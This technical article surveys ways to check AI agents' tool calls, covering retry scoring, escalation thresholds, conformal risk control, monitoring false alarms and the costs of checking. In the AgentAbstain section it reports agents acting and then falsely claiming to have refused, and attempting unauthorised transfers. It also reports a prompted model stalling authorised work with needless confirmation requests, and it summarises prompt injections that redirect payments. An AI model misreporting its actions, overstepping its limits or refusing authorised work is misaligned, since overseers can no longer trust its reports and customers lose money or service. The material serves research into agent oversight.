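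Ties made the problem worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and scored about two thirds of the pairs it compared as equal. Huang and Mueller's rule keeps the original message in a tie, so scoring this coarse would discard many repairs.

Landesberg then showed the judge two replies side by side and asked which was better, instead of having it score each one separately. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad reply, which inflates both improvement figures. In most of the other pairs, the replies came from different models or instructions, so they probably differed more than two attempts by one agent would. Still, both methods used the same judge and the same pairs.

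A pipeline could use its usual trust score to flag a message, then compare the original and new messages side by side to decide whether to replace it. The judge shouldn't know which message is the original. Repeating the comparison with the order reversed also guards against a preference for whichever message comes first.

### Why a flagged message is easy to beat

A message may score low because it is bad or because the score came out too low by chance. Any scorer that samples new answers each time, as TLM does by default, will vary somewhat from call to call. The program retries only messages with low scores, so it selects those that scored too low by chance along with those that are wrong. A new score is unlikely to be too low by the same amount, so it will usually be higher. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones.

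The size of the effect is easy to calculate. In the worked example, the scorer flags 10% of right messages. Suppose it does so purely by chance and that the retry produces another right message, no better than the first. The flagged original is in the lowest 10% of scores for right messages. The new score lands above that range 90% of the time, and when it lands inside the range it wins half the time. The replacement therefore wins with probability

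0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

Replacing one right message with another does no harm, but the same bias can also cause a worse message to replace a better one. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a mean of 0.878 for right messages and 0.725 for wrong ones. A threshold of 0.75 flags 10% of right messages and 60% of wrong ones, as in the example. If a retry turns a flagged right message into a wrong one, the wrong version still scores higher about 58% of the time.

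The bias also makes the pipeline look better than it is. Under these assumptions, correct messages that the scorer flags have an average trust score of about 0.70, and correct replacements average 0.88. When one correct message replaces another, a report on the pipeline would therefore show an average rise of about 0.18, although nothing had improved.

### A margin or a second score

One remedy is to require the new score to beat the old one by a set margin. Another is to score the original again before comparing, so that the bad luck that got it flagged no longer counts against it. Here is how each rule would do in the worked example, with the same 12 repairs and 9.5 breakages and the score distributions above:

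| Rule for flagged messages | Repairs accepted | Breakages accepted | Net gain in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Replace if the new score is higher | 97% | 58% | 6.2 |
| Replace if the new score is at least 0.10 higher | 84% | 23% | 7.9 |
| Score the original again, then replace if the new message's score is higher | 86% | 14% | 9.0 |

Scoring the original again does best here because the calculation assumes that all the variation between scores is random. Real scorers also make persistent errors. If a scorer gives a tool call a low score because it uses "9:00" instead of "09:00", it will probably do so again. If all the variation were persistent, the second score would equal the first and the gain would fall back to 6.2. An operator can find out how much a second score would help by scoring a sample of messages twice.

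The right margin depends on how often revision helps. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a set of test questions. If the true effects of rewrites average *μ* with standard deviation *s*, and the measured difference has an independent random error with standard deviation *e*, the best margin for a single decision is

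−*μe*² / *s*².

If rewrites don't change quality on average, the margin is 0 and the program should accept any measured improvement. If they lower quality by 0.02 on average, with *s* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.10, the margin is 0.08. The margin grows if rewrites are more harmful or the scores are noisier. It shrinks if some rewrites are much better than others, because a large measured gain is then more likely to be real.

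Hu and Tang's experiments with small Qwen models confirm that the score used for selection overstates progress. With 16 test questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Over whole runs, however, stricter acceptance rules did not beat simply keeping any improvement.

That negative result may not carry over to flagged messages, because selection biases their scores in the opposite direction. In Hu and Tang's loop, the current instructions won an earlier comparison, so their score is probably too high. Later versions have to beat that inflated score, which may act as an implicit margin. A message is flagged because it scored low, so the score its replacement has to beat is probably too low. The case for a margin is therefore stronger in a message pipeline, though nobody seems to have tested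 one there.

### Retrying until a message passes

Some programs compare nothing and simply retry until the verifier accepts a message. Their success depends on the agent's accuracy *a*, the share *t* of right messages that the verifier accepts and the share *f* of wrong ones. A single attempt passes with probability

*s* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Iyengar shows that, if attempts are independent and the program allows up to *N* of them, it delivers a right message with probability

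(*at* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor, *at* / *s*, is the share of passing messages that are right. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as the program keeps trying. More attempts don't change the first factor, so the chance of success can't exceed *at* / *s*.

The strict verifier in the earlier example accepts 80% of right messages and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent is right 80% of the time. At these rates, the program succeeds 64.0% of the time with one attempt, 84.5% with two, 91.0% with three and 93.8% with five. The ceiling is 94.1%, so attempts beyond the fifth add almost nothing.

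With one attempt, the program does worse than the agent would without a verifier, because this verifier rejects a fifth of the correct messages and the formula counts a case as a failure if no message passes. Iyengar found the same effect in recorded runs of a coding agent, where filtering a single attempt through a model that judged the code lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Huang and Mueller's rule avoids this loss because it always delivers one of the two messages.

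The ceiling is much lower than average for hard cases. If the same agent gets a particular kind of request right only 10% of the time, the ceiling for that request is 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%, so more than two thirds of the messages that pass are wrong. Retries are concentrated in these cases because easy ones usually pass on the first try.

Difficulty varies widely in practice. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a larger set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems that Iyengar analysed.

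Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people check mathematical solutions that had passed an automatic verifier. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before it had both a passing and a failing solution. Of the passing solutions, 28% were wrong in the easiest group, which needed two attempts, 35% in the group that needed three or four, and 49% in the group that needed five to eight. Two language models checked the same solutions and missed many of the errors, finding faults in at most 24% of the solutions in the hardest group.

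A better agent's mistakes can be harder for the verifier to catch. On a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes overall. An operator who upgrades the agent therefore needs to measure the verifier's error rates again.

Repeatedly asking the model to revise its last attempt does not get past the ceiling. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tracked up to five rounds of self-revision and found that they stopped adding information almost immediately.

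The harm a wrong message can do also limits how many times an agent should try again. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, generated 200 programs for each coding problem. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost between zero and eight points, and the score was zero if no program passed. Even with no penalty for computing time, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models, it could be zero when a wrong program lost more points than a correct one earned.

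## Setting the threshold and choosing what happens below it

A threshold should depend on what a wrong message costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs a company $50 and an employee can check one for $4. If the scorer is calibrated and gives a refund a trust score of *p*, running it unchecked costs 50 × (1 − *p*) dollars on average. Escalation is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × 50 > 4,

which is the case for any score below 0.92. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold has an expected cost as low.

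The cost of a check is easier to estimate than the cost of an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly pay. For the cost of an error, it projects how much business the company would lose when customers leave.

The formula assumes that the employee is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) replaces the 1 with the probability that the employee is right. If the employee decides correctly 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.87. The formula also assumes calibrated scores. If they run 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.92 lets through refunds whose real chance of being right is as low as 0.87.

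### A threshold for each tool

Tools differ in how much damage a mistake can do. Here are some invented costs, with the same $4 check:

| Action | Cost if wrong | Escalate below |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | $0.50 | Never |
| Change a delivery address | $10 | 0.60 |
| Issue a refund | $50 | 0.92 |
| Close an account | $400 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.92 for every action, the program would pay $4 to check an address change that scored 0.85, although the expected loss without a check is only $1.50. It would also close an account on a score of 0.95 without checking, which saves $4 but has an expected loss of $20. Huang and Mueller's escalation test used one threshold at a time for all messages.

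The threshold can also depend on the arguments of the call. If a wrong refund loses the whole amount, the threshold is 0.67 for a $12 refund and 0.997 for a $1,200 refund. An operator would need thousands of labelled refunds to check whether those scored 0.997 are correct 99.7% of the time, so it is simpler to send every refund above a certain amount to a person.

Regeneration needs a different calculation because a rewrite uses few resources but may make a right message wrong. In the last section's example, a retry fixes 40% of wrong messages and breaks 10% of right ones. At those rates, if the program always uses the new message, the expected loss for the address change is lowest when the program runs the call above a score of 0.80, regenerates the message between 0.40 and 0.80, and escalates below 0.40.

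For the $50 refund, regeneration is never the cheapest choice. Even if the original refund is certainly right, regenerating it has a 10% chance of breaking it, which costs $5 on average, more than the check. Adding the comparison of scores from that example doesn't change this. A program could still regenerate the refund and escalate if the new version also scores low, but it would rely on the scorer to catch any error that regeneration introduced.

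### Why the program should do the arithmetic

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether models weigh these costs sensibly when they decide for themselves. Eight models made predictions about loans, hotel bookings, film ratings and toxic comments. Each model received the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two OpenAI models from the same family. Model size did not predict this figure in other families either. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating raised the share of its decisions that were optimal under that weighting from 65% to 76%, and also allowing it more reasoning raised the share to 87%. A program that compares a score with a fixed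 threshold applies the threshold correctly every time, although the score may be wrong.

### How false alarms add up

If false alarms are independent, a rate of 2% per message affects about a third of flawless 20-message conversations, as in the earlier escalation example. At 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

False alarms are a bigger problem when flags lead to a handover than when they lead to a rewrite. If every flag leads to a handover, 64 of every 100 conversations that the agent would have handled perfectly go to an employee. If every flag leads to a rewrite, those 100 conversations get an average of one unnecessary rewrite each. At a harm rate of 10%, the rewrites would put an error into about one conversation in ten, and an acceptance rule would prevent some of those errors.

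To hand over only 5% of flawless conversations, the verifier must wrongly flag no more than about one correct message in 390. Checking only actions that change state also reduces unnecessary handovers. If the verifier still wrongly flagged 5% of correct messages, three checks per conversation would flag 14% of flawless conversations.

Models that watch whole runs raise many false alarms. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested models as auditors of multi-agent systems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised alarms on 43% of the runs that had no error, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 69% and GPT-4.1 on 86%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the job did so on 2.4%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) instead measured the share of safety monitors' alarms that concerned safe trajectories, and found that it ranged from 39% to 58%.

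An alternative is to let evidence build up before raising an alarm. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses signs of trouble such as repeated screens, long outputs and phrases like "not working" to monitor an agent that operates a desktop computer. At each step, it adds the new evidence to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. A long unproductive stretch therefore triggers the alarm, while the effect of one odd step soon fades.

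With false alarms limited to 10%, CURA flagged 42% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, and 6.6% of successful runs. It missed most failures that were quick and looked normal. A running total is suited to detecting a stuck agent, but catching a single wrong action, such as a mistaken refund, requires a separate check.

### Choosing a threshold from past messages

The cost formula gives a starting point, but real scores are rarely calibrated well enough to use it directly. An operator can instead measure what each threshold would have done:

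1. Choose one tool, or a group of tools with similar error costs, and draw a random sample of its past messages, at most one per conversation. Messages from the same conversation tend to share errors, so they add less information than their number suggests.
2. Have people mark each message right or wrong without seeing its score.
3. Score every message with the scorer, settings and prompt that the live pipeline will use.
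4. For each candidate threshold, count the false alarms and missed errors and add up their costs.
5. Pick the cheapest threshold and test it on labelled messages that played no part in the choice.

Candidate thresholds should be close together in the range where most scores fall. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models rate their confidence in the facts they needed for each of 817 questions, and let them answer only if their average confidence reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 had little effect, reducing wrong answers only from 10.9% to 10.5% of all questions. Raising it to 0.90 reduced them to 8.9%, while the share of questions answered fell from 94% to 88%. At 0.90, 69% of the abstentions were on questions the model could have answered correctly.

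The precision of an estimated detection rate depends more on the number of wrong messages in the labelled set than on the size of the set. If 5% of refunds are wrong, 1,000 labelled refunds contain about 50 errors. If a threshold catches 30 of these, the estimated detection rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 370 errors, or 7,400 refunds drawn at random. It takes less work to label all the low-scoring refunds and a random tenth of the rest, counting each refund in that tenth ten times.

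Changing the agent, the scorer or a prompt can change the errors and the scores, so the operator has to set the threshold again. When Kumar and colleagues replaced their agent's planning model with a stronger one, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled. A sudden change in the share of flagged messages is a useful warning, but a steady share doesn't prove that the threshold still works, because the verifier may be flagging different messages.

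### Conformal risk control

Picking the threshold that performs best on past messages gives no guarantee about its performance on future ones. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, provides such a guarantee under an assumption about how the past and future messages are related.

Suppose a company has 199 labelled refund calls and wants at most 2% of future calls to be wrong and still go through. For any threshold, let *k* be the number of wrong calls in the sample that would have passed. The company chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

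(*k* + 1) / (199 + 1) ≤ 0.02,

which allows *k* to be at most 3. The added 1 treats the next call as if it were wrong and passed.

The argument assumes the calls are exchangeable, meaning that if the new call were shuffled in among the 199 old ones, its position would carry no information. At most four of the 200 calls slip through, and the new call is no more likely than any other to be one of them, so its chance of slipping through is at most 4/200, or 2%. *CARE* (2026) states the general theorem, which needs only exchangeable cases and a loss between 0 and 1 that can't rise as the rule becomes stricter, so the scorer doesn't have to be calibrated.

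The 2% is an average over the calibration samples the company might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this average guarantee with a stricter method whose limit holds for all but a chosen share of samples. For a 1% limit, the average guarantee needs at least 99 labelled calls. The stricter method needs about 300 for 95% confidence, even if no wrong call in the sample would have passed.

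The limit is also a percentage of all calls, including those the program holds back. If the program escalates half of the refunds, 2% of all refunds can mean 4% of those it runs. Readers therefore need to know the share of cases escalated to interpret the guarantee, as they do with Cleanlab's failure rates.

Schirmer and colleagues mainly use the method to limit false alarms. They count a sound output as a false alarm if any of its step scores falls below the threshold, so the calibration already accounts for the added chance of a false alarm at each step. With 199 sound conversations and a 10% limit, an operator would choose the highest threshold that flags at most 19 of them.

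The number of errors such a monitor catches depends on its scorer. In a test on Mistral-7B's solutions to math problems, with false alarms limited to about 30%, a monitor that used a model trained to judge reasoning steps caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while one that used token probabilities caught about half.

### Separate thresholds for the arguments of a call

A tool call can be harmless in most of its arguments and dangerous in one. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, July 2026) shows how an overall limit on violations can hide this. It studies prompt injections that could, for example, redirect a payment to another account. Arguments that name a recipient or destination made up about 12% of all arguments in its data. If all violations fall on these arguments, an overall limit of 1% allows about 8% of them to be wrong.

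One method sorts tool-call arguments into roles, such as destinations, credentials, commands and ordinary content, and calibrates a threshold for each role. The scorer compares an argument's text with the user's request and with the untrusted material, and flags values that resemble the untrusted material more closely than the request. The program can then restore a trusted value, abstain or escalate.

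The researchers replayed recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a 1% limit on destinations, separate thresholds kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3%. Single-threshold alternatives either exceeded the limit for some models, by up to 20 percentage points, or left almost no tasks solved. This comparison used a scorer with access to the attacker's text, which a deployed scorer wouldn't have. A realistic scorer met a 2% limit but blocked or changed 31% of harmless arguments. When the program rejected every flagged call, the share of tasks completed fell from 35% to 10%. Restoring trusted values raised it to 25%.

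Rare roles are hard to calibrate. Credentials appeared at most 22 times in any calibration sample, and a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk roles, so the guarantee applies to the pool and not to credentials alone.

Most of the benefit came from setting a separate threshold for each role. On new models and attacks, the old per-role thresholds did as well without the conformal correction as with it, and both versions stayed within the limit every time. When the thresholds were recalibrated on new data, the correction raised the share of tests within the limit from 89% to 98%.

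A customer-service pipeline could use the same division, with a strict threshold for the booking code in a cancellation and a loose one for the wording of a note. It would need a scorer that detects wrong codes whatever their cause, because the researchers' scorer detects only the influence of untrusted text.

### ToolChain-CRC and whole trajectories

In June 2026, Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, applied conformal risk control to complete trajectories. A final answer can look sound even though the agent retrieved the wrong document on the way, so their program gives each step a risk score, where higher is worse. It combines the scores *S*₁ to *S*_T into

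1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂) … (1 − *S*_T).

Twenty steps with a risk of 0.05 each give a trajectory score of 0.64. The program uses past trajectories labelled by people or trusted checks to calibrate the highest score it will accept. Above that score, it abstains, retrieves again, calls a safer tool or passes the case to a person. The full version gives more weight to past trajectories that resemble current ones and becomes more cautious when few do.

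The live test used a simple agent that retrieved passages and sometimes called a counting tool, without a commercial language model. Opoku and Banahene calibrated on easier tasks and then made retrieval and tool use much harder. The target was for at most 8% of all tasks to fail and still be accepted:

| Method | Failed and accepted | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the final answer | 35.5% | 56.4% |
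| ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% | 86.4% |

ToolChain-CRC met the target mostly by accepting very few tasks. It accepted 13.6% of them, and 5.5% of all tasks were accepted despite a failure somewhere. About 40% of the accepted tasks had therefore failed, and this is the rate that matters to a customer who receives one of the results.

### When live cases differ from the labelled ones

A guarantee based on past cases can fail when live cases differ from them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved calibrated thresholds from one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among the delivered answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 moves.

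Rahman and colleagues show that the live risk can exceed the target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which is the largest difference between any event's probability among the old cases and its probability among the new ones. If one live refund in ten is of an entirely new kind, the rate could reach 12% against a target of 2%.

Regeneration also changes the messages that a pipeline has to score. Suppose a company calibrates its threshold on conversations recorded without any checks and then turns on regeneration. After the first replaced message, the conversation takes a path that the original agent might never have taken. The program also selects replacements by score, which favours errors that the scorer rates too highly.

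The problem is smaller if the only response to an alarm is to end the run, because everything before the alarm happens just as it did in the recordings. But escalation still leaves a gap in the data, since nobody sees how the agent would have finished the conversation.

An operator can reduce the mismatch by calibrating on conversations recorded with the whole pipeline running, and by continuing to label a random sample that includes flagged messages. Each new threshold changes the conversations again, so small adjustments are safer than large ones. Some methods are designed for data that change over time, but Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Conformal Selective Acting* that the usual online versions limit only the long-run average. A bad week can then go unnoticed if other weeks are good.

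### The minimum share of cases to hold back

No choice of threshold can avoid a certain amount of abstention. Let *μ* be the agent's error rate and *α* the highest error rate the company will accept among the messages that go through. In the best case, every message the program holds back is wrong. If it holds back a share *b*, the remaining error rate is (*μ* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), and keeping this at or below *α* requires

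*b* ≥ (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

For an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and a target of 2%, the minimum is 0.08/0.98, or about 8%.

Real scorers have to hold back more messages than a perfect one would. The scorer in the last section's example flags 60% of wrong messages and 10% of right ones. It would flag 15% of this agent's messages, and 4.7% of the rest would still be wrong. A stricter threshold might lower that to 2%, but it would also flag more right messages.

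Kotte uses this minimum to test whether a target error rate is realistic before calibrating. When finding names in news text, a 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24%, so it would have to abstain on at least 16% of inputs to meet a 10% target. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% would have to abstain on at least 36%.

The same reasoning explains why ToolChain-CRC intervened so often in its live test. Retrieval alone failed in 91% of the harder tasks. To keep accepted failures to 8% of all tasks, any method would have had to intervene in at least 83%, so ToolChain-CRC's 86% was close to the minimum. Completing more tasks would have required a better agent. Regeneration can partly do this, because a successful rewrite lowers the agent's error rate.

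### Choosing a response

A low score shows that a message may be wrong but not what to do about it. The best response depends on what is missing:

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | The model has probably made an occasional slip | May repeat the error or break a right message |
| Look something up | A record can settle the doubt | Adds delay and may not settle it |
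| Ask the customer | Only the customer knows the answer | Unnecessary questions are annoying |
| Escalate | A mistake would be expensive, or policy requires a person | Uses an employee's time |
| Stop | Nobody is available and acting would be worse than doing nothing | Turns every false alarm into a failed task |

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that the agent ask for the specific detail if a required argument is missing. If the agent can't confirm something about the current state, it should make one limited check and hand over if that fails. If the action makes a commitment the customer has not approved, the agent should describe exactly what it will do and ask for approval.

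They tested a program that applied such checks before each tool call, in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel management and server administration. Instructing GPT-4o to pause when necessary, without the program, raised the share of hazardous actions it blocked from 53% to 83%. But the share of properly authorised actions it carried out fell from 79% to 4%, because it kept asking for confirmation it already had. With the program, GPT-4o blocked 90% of hazardous actions and carried out 92% of authorised ones. There were only 24 authorised scenarios, so the 92% figure has a wide margin of error, but the fall from 19 successes to one without the program is unlikely to be due to chance.

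Questions work best when they are easy to answer. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a question with fixed options and a default in case no answer comes in time. For a cancellation, the default should be to leave both orders alone. *CHAP* also treats frequent abstentions as a sign of other problems, such as missing tools or unclear policies. If a program flags many refunds because the agent can't see delivery dates, giving the agent those dates will help more than adjusting the threshold.

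Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent shows how much the response to an alarm matters. Without intervention, the agent solved 80.3% of 361 tasks. Stopping every flagged run would have reduced this to 72.3%, because some of those runs went on to succeed. In another test, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, responded to alarms by correcting the agent or having it plan again. This turned 23 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures, raising the success rate to 84.5%. Some of those changes are probably due to chance variation between runs.

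### AgentAbstain: whether agents know when not to act

An agent that recognised its own doubtful cases would need less outside checking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

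Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling 59.5% of the pairs correctly, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. They did worst when evidence conflicted (28% of pairs correct) and best when tools were missing (67%). Later Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by abstaining more accurately, while later GPT-5 models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. The test predates the current models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

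The agents took no extra care before actions that change data. Among tasks where they should have abstained, they refused 63% of those that involved such an action and 62% of those that asked only for information. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents acted first and then claimed to have refused. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the runs that involved changing data. Seven models, for example, cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

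In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, a tool result had already contained the warning, and the agent went ahead anyway. A verifier that reads those results before the next call runs would have access to the same warning.

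## Which messages to check and what checking costs

A verifier that reads every message costs money and time even when the agent makes no mistakes. Let *A* be the cost of the agent's own call, *S* the cost of scoring a message, *f* the share of messages that the scorer flags and *R* the cost of regenerating one. In a pipeline like the one Huang and Mueller built, the expected cost per message is

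*A* + *S* + *f*(*R* + *S*).

The second *S* is there because the program also scores the new message.

### The price of a score

Huang and Mueller give no cost figures, but a price list is enough for an estimate. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the small Claude Haiku 5.5. Suppose a Sonnet agent reads 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and conversation, and writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning. That call costs 2.5 cents. The scorer reads the same text plus the message and writes a 200-token verdict, which costs about 0.1 cents with Haiku and 2.3 cents with Sonnet. If the scorer flags 12.5% of messages, as in the earlier example, 1,000 messages cost:

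| Scorer | Scoring | Regenerating and rescoring | Total, with the agent's $25 | Multiple of the agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $25 | 1.0 |
| Haiku, one verdict | $1.15 | $3.44 | $30 | 1.2 |
| Haiku, plus eight samples | $11.15 | $4.69 | $41 | 1.6 |
| Sonnet, one verdict | $23.00 | $6.18 | $54 | 2.2 |
| Sonnet, plus eight samples | $223.00 | $31.18 | $279 | 11.2 |

The eight samples are TLM's default, and each is a repeated attempt as long as the agent's own message. If Haiku instead scores each message with a single verdict, regenerating costs three times as much as scoring. In the earlier example, 95 of the 125 flagged messages were right, so about three quarters of the spending on regeneration was unnecessary. Reducing false alarms would therefore save more than finding a cheaper scorer.

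All but the last of these sums are small compared with the cost of an employee's time. If an employee's check costs $4, one needless handover costs almost as much as having Haiku check 1,000 messages.

Using a smaller model as the scorer loses some accuracy. *TLM Lite* (Goh, 2024) compared TLM scores from GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on GPT-4o's answers to questions from five datasets. With the smaller model, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on trivia, from 0.85 to 0.77 on school science and from 0.72 to 0.67 on medical diagnosis, but hardly changed on two sets of mathematics problems. TLM's extra calls to the small model were still useful, because when GPT-4o mini only rated each answer from 1 to 5, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.69. This was Cleanlab's own test, on single questions and with 2024 models, and it provides little evidence about tool calls.

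Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* says the default settings are not designed for low cost. It advises developers to start with them, look at the scores on their own data, and then try a smaller model or a cheaper preset. This is sensible if the developer also measures how many errors the cheaper setup misses.

Caching can make checking a message cost more than generating it. Each call in an agent's loop repeats nearly all of the previous input, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million if they are cached. If 9,500 of the 10,000 input tokens are cached, a call by a Fable agent costs about 2.7 cents instead of 10. A Fable scorer that starts from an uncached prompt would then cost 9.2 cents, more than three times as much as the agent's call. The program can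 avoid most of this extra cost by starting every scoring request with the same instructions and transcript and putting the proposed message last, so that the scorer builds up its own cache.

### Waiting for the score

Chat programs usually display text while the model is still writing it. A pipeline that may reject a message can't do this, because the customer would read the message before it was scored. The customer has to wait for the whole message, then for the score, and sometimes for a second message and its score. Goh suggests displaying the text immediately and adding the score afterwards. This removes the wait, but the pipeline can then only warn the customer about a message, not withhold it.

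Ta and colleagues measured the delay with GPT-4o as both agent and reviewer and up to five rounds of feedback:

| | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, per request, no reviewer | 1.27 s | 0.79 s | 3.53 s |
| BFCL, per request, with reviewer | 7.87 s | 4.44 s | 22.1 s |
| τ²-bench, per conversation, no reviewer | 158.7 s | 116.2 s | 469.1 s |
| τ²-bench, per conversation, with reviewer | 384.3 s | 259.0 s | 988.0 s |

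Mean latency rose 6.2-fold on BFCL and 2.4-fold on τ²-bench. The multiple is smaller on τ²-bench mainly because a turn there already took about four seconds without a reviewer. The review added nearly the same time on both benchmarks, about 5.6 seconds per turn on τ²-bench and 6.6 seconds per request on BFCL. Ta and colleagues attribute the smaller multiple to the overhead being spread over about 40 turns per conversation, but the reviewer ran about once per turn, so the overhead grew with the conversation.

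Nearly six extra seconds per turn may be acceptable in a text chat but would be awkward in a phone call. The slowest cases also matter, since one BFCL request in twenty took more than 22 seconds. A small scorer that returns one number should be much faster than a reviewer that writes criticism. Ta and colleagues suggest training a small model as the reviewer, or reviewing only uncertain cases.

The program can also avoid much of the delay from checking lookups. A lookup changes nothing, so the program can run it while the scorer is still scoring the call, and discard the result if the score is low.

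### Checks that pay for themselves

A failed tool call costs money too. The agent has to read the error, work out what went wrong and try again, and each step resends the whole conversation to the model. In the older coding runs that Shan and colleagues analysed, recovering from a call with a false assumption took a median of three extra steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30% of cases the agent never retried the command.

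The researchers tested StateMirror, their detector for such calls, live on an agent based on Qwen3.8. The agent attempted 475 coding tasks, and the detector found a faulty call worth blocking in 79 of them. The researchers replayed each of these runs up to the faulty call, blocked it and let the agent continue. Compared with the original runs, average time fell from 739 to 623 seconds (15.8%), steps from 56.0 to 52.7 (6.0%) and tokens from 805,000 to 710,000 (11.8%). The number of tasks solved did not change.

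These savings apply only to the runs in which the check found a problem. If the other 396 runs used about as many tokens each, the saving over all 475 was about 2%. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because an agent that continues twice from the same point can take different steps.

Even a saving of 2% is a profit if the check costs almost nothing, as StateMirror does. A rough calculation shows how cheap a check has to be. In another of the live runs, StateMirror correctly predicted 46 failures in 3,829 actions. If each would have cost 22,400 tokens, the check saves

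46 / 3,829 × 22,400 ≈ 270 tokens per action.

The model judges in the same study used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action, at least seven times as many as they could have saved. A judge whose tokens cost a twentieth as much as the agent's could break even on token costs if it caught the same failures, but the judges tested were slower and less accurate than StateMirror.

Checking saves tokens this way only when the call would have failed visibly. A wrong refund raises no error and wastes no tokens, so the reason to check refunds is the money a mistake could cost.

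### SABER's check before each change

Cuadron and colleagues built SABER to intervene only before mutating actions, which make up about one step in six. It has three parts:

1. **Confirmation.** When the agent's model proposes a mutating action, an auxiliary model describes the call in plain language, with its preconditions and effects, and asks the customer to confirm. The agent's model reads the reply and writes its next action.
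2. **Targeted reflection.** Before a mutating action, the auxiliary model inserts a short summary of the relevant rules and tool constraints into the agent's reasoning. This is meant to help with long conversations, in which models tend to lose track of instructions they read much earlier.
3. **Context cleaning.** The auxiliary model divides the conversation into blocks and summarises them. The agent then sees only the blocks most relevant to the customer's latest request, so that old confirmations don't crowd out current facts.

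After the customer replies to a confirmation request, SABER runs the agent's next action without asking again. This prevents endless confirmations, but if the customer objects and the agent revises the call, the revised call runs without confirmation.

The researchers tested SABER on the original τ-bench tasks and on τ-Bench Verified, their corrected version. The figures are success rates averaged over three runs, before and after adding SABER:

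| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% → 63.3% | 45.3% → 62.6% | 51.3% → 56.0% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% → 78.2% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% |
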